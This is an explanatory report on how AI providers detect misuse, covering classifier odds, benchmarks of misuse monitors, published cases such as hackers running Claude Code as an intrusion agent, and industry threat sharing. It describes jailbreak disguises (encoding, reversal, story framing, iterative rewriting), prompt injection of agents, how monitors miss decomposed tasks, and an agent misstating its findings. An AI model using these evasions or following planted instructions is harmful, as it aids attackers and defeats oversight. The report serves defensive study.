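New odds = old odds × (share of misusers who show the signal ÷ share of honest users who show it)

In the example service, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser start at about 1 to 100,000. A flag from the sensitive classifier multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, which gives about 1 to 105. The second check multiplies them by 95, which makes them nearly even. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with a banned account, and that this is true of 5% of misusers and 0.1% of honest users. The odds rise to about 45 to 1, or a 98% probability of misuse. This calculation assumes that the three signals are independent, and it could wrongly implicate a family that shares a card with a banned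 relative.

Providers can treat accounts differently before they are sure enough to ban anyone. OpenAI judged its model Astra capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. With this model, it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It also lets its monitors use more context for these accounts, as part of a wider effort to follow activity across conversations. This makes it harder for users to hide a harmful task by splitting it into harmless-looking requests, at least within one account.

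To catch a task that someone has split between accounts, the provider has to link those accounts. It can look for shared payment details, internet addresses and unusual phrases, or for similar sign-up times. None of these is conclusive. For example, thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and many strangers copy the same popular prompt from a website.

Human investigators have to decide what the links mean. They can check whether a company exists, look up a web address in a database of known attacks and read a conversation alongside the account's other activity. They handle some ambiguous cases better than current automatic systems, but they are slow, and their work exposes private conversations to strangers. Wider studies, such as Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, also draw on their findings.

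A tip from outside can spare the provider most of the search. Suppose a bank reports a web address used in a fraud, and one in ten of the accounts that have mentioned the address belongs to a misuser. Among those accounts, about 99% of the sensitive classifier's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 1% across the whole service. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but misuse is 10,000 times as common among these accounts. Such tips often come after someone has been harmed, and sometimes after the provider has deleted the records.

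### What OpenAI reports about deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards at three stages: research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses in which a model has tools. Before a public release, the company examines alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the model's protections against misuse.

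"Most" means that OpenAI may not monitor some customers' use. Many of the measures also address models that act outside their instructions, rather than customers who misuse them. A model did this in a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For example, EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, but this would do little about a customer who uses a well-behaved model to write scam messages.

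Monitoring for the two dangers can still interrupt the same people. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that did not seem related to cybersecurity.

None of this shows how accurate the monitors are. To show that, a provider would have to publish the share of misuse its monitors catch and the share of legitimate use they flag. Even the provider can only estimate the share of misuse caught. The best public evidence comes from researchers who test other detectors on examples they have labelled themselves.

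### General models against specialised detectors

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared commercial and free misuse detectors with general language models given a simple instruction to classify a request as harmful or benign. The title refers to a pattern in AI research in which general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that experts design by hand.

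The researchers collected 990 requests in 11 categories, from harassment to weapons. GPT-4 first classified them as benign, borderline or harmful, and two AI safety experts reviewed its classifications. The researchers then turned the requests into more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some used a simple code or reversed the text, some put the request in a story, and some came from another AI model that kept rewriting a request until it worked.

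| Detector | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Benign requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised, using GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
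| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The two columns of catch rates in the paper's summary appear to have swapped headings. The rates labelled "adversarial" match the paper's separate breakdown of direct requests, so the table here lists them under direct requests.

LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful requests. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such detectors pick up surface features of known jailbreaks rather than the meaning of the request. That seems right, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard, which Meta built to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, not harmful topics in general. NeMo, which gives GPT-3.5 a detailed prompt, caught nearly as many plainly worded harmful requests as GPT-4 did, though its main weakness was false alarms.

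Meta built Llama Guard 4 to judge content, so it is a fairer test. It caught 70% of direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while all six general models caught 100%. But it caught 47% of requests for expert advice, and none of the general models caught more than 30%. Each category had only about 30 harmful requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. GPT-4 also helped label the requests, which may have raised its score, although the researchers kept a separate set for evaluating it.

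The models also answered many requests that they themselves classified as harmful, up to 30% of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. A provider could therefore prevent some misuse just by having the model classify each request before answering it. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Even the best performer could not serve as the only check on a large service, because a false positive rate of 1.5% among a billion honest users means 15 million false alarms, 15 times as many as the sensitive classifier produced in the earlier example. Mariaccia and colleagues' results are strong evidence against relying on certain products from 2025. However, they could not test the private monitors of large providers such as Anthropic, so their results are only weak evidence about how well those providers detect misuse.

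### Catching harm at the right moment

A detector that checks single requests is of limited use for agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly reads the conversation, writes text or uses a tool such as an email program, and reads the result. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors follow agents across about 6,200 transcripts.

The University of Oxford researchers studied decomposition and prompt injection. They use "prompt injection" to mean that someone plants an instruction in an email or other material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it. In these cases, the misuser is the person who planted the instruction, and the user is usually a victim.

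A flag is most useful if it comes after the agent has started to do something harmful and before it has finished. Researchers call this period the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email. It then collects passwords from the replies and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to get the data back.

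The monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Let t* be the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold, with t* = ∞ if none does, and let W be the harm window. The researchers look for the monitor and threshold that

maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful transcript)
subject to P(t* < ∞ | benign transcript) ≤ 0.1.

The monitor should raise its first alarm inside the window as often as possible, while raising an alarm on at most 10% of benign transcripts. Without that limit, a monitor could catch more harm simply by flagging more transcripts, including benign ones.

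They also report a more common measure, the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor catches against the share of benign ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. If three harmful transcripts score 9, 7 and 4 and three benign ones score 6, 3 and 2, the harmful one scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

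The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all using Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. "Caught" means a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, and "in time" means a first flag inside the harm window, both within the 10% limit.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition: AUC | Caught | In time | Injection: AUC | Caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
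| Judges the agent's action from the current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 100% | 95% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 100% | 90% |

The monitor that judged content was hardly better than guessing on injected instructions. Its lowest false positive rate at any threshold was 63%, well above the 10% limit. This is partly because the agent in the benign transcripts met the same kind of planted instruction but refused to follow it. Harmful and benign transcripts therefore contained similar malicious text and differed only in the agent's actions.

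This result qualifies the bitter lesson. The monitor that failed and the one that nearly always succeeded used the same general model and read the same conversations, but the researchers asked them to judge different things. A capable model is therefore not enough if its instructions direct it to the wrong evidence. Specialised training is also not necessarily a weakness. Mariaccia and colleagues regard Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as a promising example of the general approach, because Anthropic builds them from general language models. Later work supports the view that a detector needs a broad understanding of language, whether or not engineers then train it for a special task.

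On decomposed tasks, even the best monitor raised its first alarm on time in only half the harmful transcripts. Almost all the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring, which inflated the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of on-time alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

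An alarm that comes a few messages early can ruin legitimate work if it stops the agent automatically, but it may be an advantage if it only prompts an investigator to look at the account. What the alarm does matters in the same way when the agent has just refused to help. With most models in the benchmark, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed, but a provider might reasonably want to know that someone had asked, as long as it did not treat the request as proof of a crime.

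The limit of 10% is far too lenient for a large public service. If a billion honest users each produced one transcript, it would allow 100 million false alarms. The transcripts are also artificial, because Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages and invented their tool results. AI models marked where the harm began in the decomposed tasks, and two models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. The attackers in the benchmark did not adapt to the monitors, but real attackers would. The comparison between monitors is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which probably overstate how well the same monitors would do in practice.

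### Where monitoring has gaps

Some customers pay for or negotiate agreements under which the provider does not keep their data. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this. Classifiers and probes can still act while the model answers, but investigators cannot read the conversations afterwards, and the provider loses much of the history that would strengthen a weak signal of misuse. It therefore has to rely more on checking customers in advance. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more suitable for users who handle sensitive or classified information.

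A reseller, meaning a company that builds an app on someone else's model, may send thousands of people's requests through one account. The model's provider can then see a harmful request but not who made it, and closing the account would cut off everyone who uses the app. The provider often has to ask the reseller to find the person responsible, but the reseller may be slow, have kept no records or be involved in the misuse.

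Large cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms have developed. The cloud company then knows the customer's identity and may control the logs, while the developer knows most about how people misuse the model. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised Microsoft employees review content that automatic classifiers have flagged. In 2025, Amazon assured customers of Bedrock, which offers models from various companies, that those companies could not see customers' prompts. This protects customers' secrets, but it also means a developer may not notice when one group uses its model both directly and through a cloud service.

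Many of the signals that providers rely on fail when credentials are stolen. Someone who steals a company's API key, the secret code that lets its software use a model, also gains the company's clean history, verified identity and payment details. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI Service and selling the access to others. A provider can look for sudden changes, such as requests from a new country or a jump in volume at night. It can then cancel the key without banning the customer, who may learn of the theft only from the provider or from a very large bill. A thief who makes few requests and keeps to the customer's usual hours is much harder to find.

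## What misuse has been caught, and what does the record show?

Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own services. These reports are good evidence that particular people used a model in particular ways, but much weaker evidence of how common misuse is or how fast it is growing.

### From a lead to a published case

Some investigations start with an outside tip or by chance. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes finding a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. According to The Decoder, OpenAI discovered a scam, which it called "Wrong Number", after the scammers happened to text one of its investigators.

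Investigators then try to work out which accounts belong together and who runs them. Users sometimes reveal this themselves. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location to evade Anthropic's block on users in Iran, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which state institutions they worked for. In other cases the evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in mainland China because they wrote in the simplified characters used there and mostly worked mainland office hours.

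When a provider is confident enough, it bans the accounts and shares details that others can search for. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account belonging to a French advertising agency. It then published the technical identifier the sites shared so that other companies could find them too. Providers sometimes also warn the victims or the authorities.

Providers publish misuse cases as the last step in their response, if they publish them at all. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from hacking to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse".

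### Spying with an AI agent

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group of hackers it labelled GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the affected organisations.

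*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the campaign worked. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available security testing tools. Most hackers who misused Claude had asked it to write code or give advice, but this agent carried out much of the intrusion itself. It mapped networks, decided what to examine next, used stolen credentials to reach further systems and gathered tens of thousands of internal records. People set the overall direction and controlled the final step of copying the data out.

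The victims included government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries, so Anthropic stopped the campaign only after it had done damage. Anthropic reported in November that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its work.

A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, automated even the maintenance of its tools. Anthropic described the case in September 2026 and said its findings matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces, diplomats and drone manufacturers.

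Security companies normally learn to recognise a piece of malware and then block it everywhere, which forces the attackers to build something new. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for when a security product recognised its malware, then rewrite the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic thinks this could, "at least in theory", shift the burden back onto defenders. How far it does so in practice depends on how quickly defenders can automate their own work.

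The group stole a great deal before Anthropic stopped it:

- the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components
- the complete development software for a drone's vision system
- mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry. Its account of the case leaves out how it found the group and when the operation began, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it acted. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, which suggests that Anthropic did not catch it early.

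### Three weeks on a stolen key

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. During break-ins, the affiliates also took API keys that victims used to reach AI models. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, at its owner's expense, to attack other organisations. Those organisations included a French retail chain, which the attacker broke into, and a nonprofit that had already suffered a breach.

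Three weeks is a long time in this kind of crime. In one case, according to Anthropic, the affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Noticing a stolen key within a day would be fast for a provider, but still too late to help that company.

In their wider activity, the affiliates copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also went through one software company to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. It stressed that the attackers had stolen the keys from its customers and had not broken into its own systems, which is relevant to who was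 at fault but made no difference to the retail chain.

In another case, from spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

### A campaign that went ahead without the model

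OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model had refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on what the Chinese authorities called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the campaign had later gone ahead without ChatGPT.

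They also described many earlier operations against critics of the Chinese government, at home and abroad. The work involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and the methods ranged from mass posting to forging documents and impersonating US officials. OpenAI found public online activity that matched some of these descriptions, but it relied largely on what one user had typed, and officials who report to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate.

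The refusal worked as OpenAI intended but doesn't seem to have prevented the campaign. The ban took one account away from an organisation that, according to the same reports, also ran AI models on its own computers. OpenAI mainly gained knowledge, much of which it would have missed if it had banned the user immediately after the refused request. Providers often have to choose between banning an account early and letting it continue, which can reveal the rest of an operation but gives the account's owner more help in the meantime.

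### Fake journalists and an unwitting think tank

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two propaganda operations that had reached the public through organisations and writers who seemed independent. It rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised the scale in 2020. Most campaigns that OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that OpenAI gave one of these operations a 5 and the other a 4.

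The Russian operation, which got the 5, aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". The centre's Latin American staff apparently did genuine research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also circulated fakes, including an audio clip they released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In the clip, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

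In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one of the events. After a Polish news outlet reported on that event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry.

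The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used their names to offer small and medium-sized outlets articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of OpenAI's report. The fake journalists were getting published for about 15 months, but the operation's social media comments attracted little attention.

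OpenAI banned the accounts. It also told the relevant authorities about both cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

A rating of 5 describes how far the whole operation reached, and AI may have contributed little to that. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors and made only a minority of their propaganda with it. A stricter model would have refused little of this, since an office report is an ordinary request. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work, and that this "helped get them caught". He thought AI had mattered more to the Iranians, because it helped them write English that editors accepted as authentic.

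### A study of 832 banned accounts

To look beyond single cases, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included an account only if Anthropic knew enough about its activity to classify it under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample was neither random nor a full set of the accounts banned.

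They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled they seemed, what outside intelligence indicated about them, and how they tried to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could help with the harm, and through which product. Products that can automate actions, such as Claude Code and the API, score highest.
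- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them together instead, so that a dangerous case would still stand out if one was missing. For example, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, which gives a total of 60 rather than a product of 0. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

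Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 (67%) used it to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and this technique predicted a high score better than any other.

Skill predicted much less. Guru and colleagues compared the points for skill with the rest of the score and found a correlation of r = 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest. The number of techniques an account used was also a weak predictor of its score. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

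This is a useful warning to providers that look for dangerous users mainly among those who sound like experts. But Claude graded users' skill from their requests and tool use, and random grading errors would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid a ban. The result therefore does not show how much skill matters among attackers in general.

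The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. A hypothetical example shows that better detection could produce the whole increase.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
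|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers on the service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers on the service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk attackers caught | 400 | 400 |
| Higher-risk attackers caught | 200 | 510 |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

The attackers in this example have not changed, but the provider has become better at catching the dangerous ones, which should be its goal.

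As evidence that the change was real, Guru and colleagues point out that banned users increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already entered. For example, requests related to finding the accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9% more common. But these requests would also become more common among banned users if the provider got better at catching serious attackers. The scoring could also have had an effect, since users gain points for moving from ordinary chat to Claude Code. That probably matters less, because the researchers found no significant difference in risk between users of different products.

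Some of the rise is probably real, since models became much better at long tasks during that year, but the study can't show how much. It also can't support the researchers' claim that the number of attackers is growing, because they selected the accounts by how much Anthropic knew about them.

### From limited help to autonomous operations

Providers' descriptions of misuse have changed a great deal. In February 2024, OpenAI thought its models gave hackers only limited extra help. By June 2025, it was describing people who used automated loops of requests to produce convincing fake CVs for remote technology jobs. In October 2025, it still emphasised that a meaningful share of threat activity consisted of dual-use requests, such as translating text or modifying code.

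A month later Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case. In September 2026, it reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described, and that hackers ranging from state services to lone individuals had adopted similar methods. Some of the operations ran for hours or days with very little supervision.

Better technology must explain part of this change. The state hackers of 2024 typed questions into a chat program, whereas many later ones used agents. The companies were also describing different things, since OpenAI's early judgement covered five groups it had caught, while Anthropic's later one covers cases it picked for being new. In the 832-account study, which is less selective, most people were still using Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it inside a victim's network. The evidence shows that AI-run intrusions happen, but not that they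 are typical.

Anthropic also notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It adds that a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The main change was that a few people could do work that used to need a team.

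Propaganda has changed less. OpenAI said the October 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Its February 2026 report found that some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the difference seemed to come mainly from how popular the accounts already were. An AI model can write a thousand posts in a few minutes, but it can't easily get people to read them. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media broadcast the material.

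### Gaps in the public record

Providers have an interest in which cases they publish, because a report can make a company look vigilant or its model look powerful, and some reports concern its business. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that were stirring up opposition to American data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI "is not a neutral party", since it was trying to raise money to build them. However, the report did not exaggerate the threat. OpenAI rated the campaigns at 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale and did not claim that foreigners were driving the opposition.

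A more basic problem is that the record contains only misuse that someone noticed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. Their stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the report would look the same if attackers had used these models undetected. Some cases also become public without a provider's report. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Reuters story, based on data from the security company Gambit Security, that Russian-speaking criminals had used the coding assistant Cursor to break into seven companies that year.

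A provider could estimate how much it misses by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose its own systems find 100 criminal networks in a year, outside researchers separately find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The provider has caught 20 of the researchers' 50, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all networks, there are about 250 in total (100 ÷ 0.4). The two lists together contain 130, so about 120 remain unknown. In practice the total would probably be higher, because clumsy networks are easier for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

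The harm in known cases is also uncertain. Anthropic explains that it can often see a propaganda operation while the operators are still preparing it, but loses sight of it once the material leaves Claude. Providers then depend on public sources or on the operators' boasts, which can be false. The Russians behind the fake think tank, for example, took credit for events they had not caused. Independent evidence exists for some cases. OpenAI notes that the FBI issued a public warning about scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money victims had already lost to fraud.

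An operation can continue after its accounts are banned. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him or his associates to try again. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operation was back on OpenAI's service and was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI could ban the new accounts, but only the other companies could block the use of their tools.

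## What do AI developers share with one another?

A provider that bans a group such as "Stop News" can warn other AI companies, whose models the group could still use. Each of those companies may have seen only a harmless-looking part of the operation.

In April 2026, Anthropic found a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and wrote to at least 25,000 real ones, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Another company's small model suggested replies for the real workers paid to make video calls, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. The other providers probably had even less evidence of misuse, since suggesting a friendly reply or touching up a portrait is not suspicious. Anthropic banned the studio's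 accounts and told the other providers how the studio had used their models.

### How much time a warning saves

Suppose a fraud ring uses four providers, moving to the next whenever one bans it. Working alone, each provider takes 30 days to detect the ring. If they share nothing, the ring has 4 × 30, or 120, days of access. If the first provider warns the other three, and the warning cuts their detection time to 5 days, the ring has 30 + 3 × 5, or 45, days of access.

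Sharing has no effect on the first 30 days, so it mainly protects later victims. The figure of 45 also depends on the warning arriving immediately and the ring looking the same to every provider. Neither is likely, and the estimate changes a good deal without these conditions.

| What happens | Days of access |
|---|---|
| No provider shares anything | 120 |
| The warning arrives at once, and everyone recognises the ring | 45 |
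| The warning arrives 20 days after the first ban, so the second provider takes 25 days | 65 |
| The ring changes its details, and each later provider has an even chance of recognising it | about 83 on average |
| The ring changes its details so thoroughly that nobody recognises it | 120 |

Warnings based on names, payment cards and internet addresses go out of date quickly because these details are often easy to change. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. The platform also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI developers and with government authorities, but the operator was back within days and was using new identities within weeks. A description of how a group works, such as how it collects its victims'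 money, probably stays useful for longer.

If the ring uses all four providers at once, the benefit of a warning depends on how much their detection times differ. If each provider takes 30 days to detect the ring, all four ban it on the same day and a warning makes no difference. But if they take 10, 20, 40 and 50 days, which also averages 30, a warning from the fastest provider ends the ring's access on day 15 rather than day 50.

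When providers share information, mistakes can spread as easily as accurate findings. If one provider wrongly links a small business to a scam and warns the others, the business could lose its accounts with all of them. A provider that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a lead and look for evidence on its own service, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's information in 2024.

### The agreement of March 2025

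The main rules on what warnings AI developers may send one another, and what recipients may do with them, come from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed a voluntary agreement to share more information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had already helped to brief researchers at member firms on Anthropic's published jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports.

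They can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who may be responsible and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, or a model's ability to act by itself.

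The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine things a recipient may do with the information, all of them limited to safety and security:

- improve threat detection and build up threat intelligence, such as profiles of threat actors
- develop safer models, for example by generating training data that addresses a known gap
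- prepare plans for responding to incidents
- design tests of a model's safety and security
- strengthen safeguards against known methods of attack
- carry out safety research
- write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety
- improve systems that monitor for misuse, unauthorised access or odd behaviour
- find and fix weaknesses in its own systems

These limits protect the sender. A company that gives its rivals working jailbreaks reveals where its own model is weak, and it would be reluctant to share them if rivals could use them in advertising or to build a better product. Some limits must be hard to enforce, though. For example, training data that teaches a model to handle chemistry questions safely may also make it better at chemistry. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement do not explain how a member would discover that another had broken the rules.

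The Forum also built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure, which keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures that members comply with antitrust law. Antitrust is a concern because six competitors that share information about customers could also coordinate their prices, or agree to shut out someone who threatens their business but poses no danger to the public.

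The agreement covers much less than providers could usefully tell each other. It concentrates on serious risks to national security and public safety, so the dating apps and a ring that sells fake investments to pensioners would probably fall outside it. The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope, saying it brings together the teams who work on these risks and gives them information they can act on. An open-ended scheme could overwhelm them with reports of little value. That is reasonable, but it leaves ordinary fraud to less formal contacts between companies.

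In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on how models should handle dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not describe them or say how many warnings were sent or how long they took to arrive. The results are plausible, but they come from the organisation that runs the scheme, and outsiders cannot check them.

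The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. It also wants to explore channels to governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Why sharing is not the same as reporting

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose a provider discovers that someone almost got past its classifiers to obtain advice on a biological weapon. Telling other developers how the person did this is information sharing. If the attempt had succeeded, the provider might have had a legal duty to notify a government body, which is incident reporting. Incident response means closing the account, fixing the weakness and finding out what the person obtained.

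Sharing is usually voluntary and continuous, with information flowing in every direction, whereas a report normally goes from a company to an authority after an event that meets some legal definition. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. In the example, a warning about a near miss would then become an admission to a regulator. The company's lawyers would probably advise staff to say as little as possible, and other developers would lose the chance to fix the same weakness before someone exploited it.

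The Forum also warns against defining reportable incidents too broadly, since the authority could then overlook a serious case among thousands of trivial ones. If a deadline forces a company to explain the cause of an incident before it has finished investigating, its report may well be wrong. The authority may also lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

These arguments are sound within limits, but they also suit the Forum's members, who have an interest in avoiding broad legal duties. The arguments support protecting companies from automatic penalties for what they tell each other about near misses, but not letting companies decide which serious incidents to report to a government. The Forum accepts that formal reporting has a separate purpose.

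### Copying by competitors

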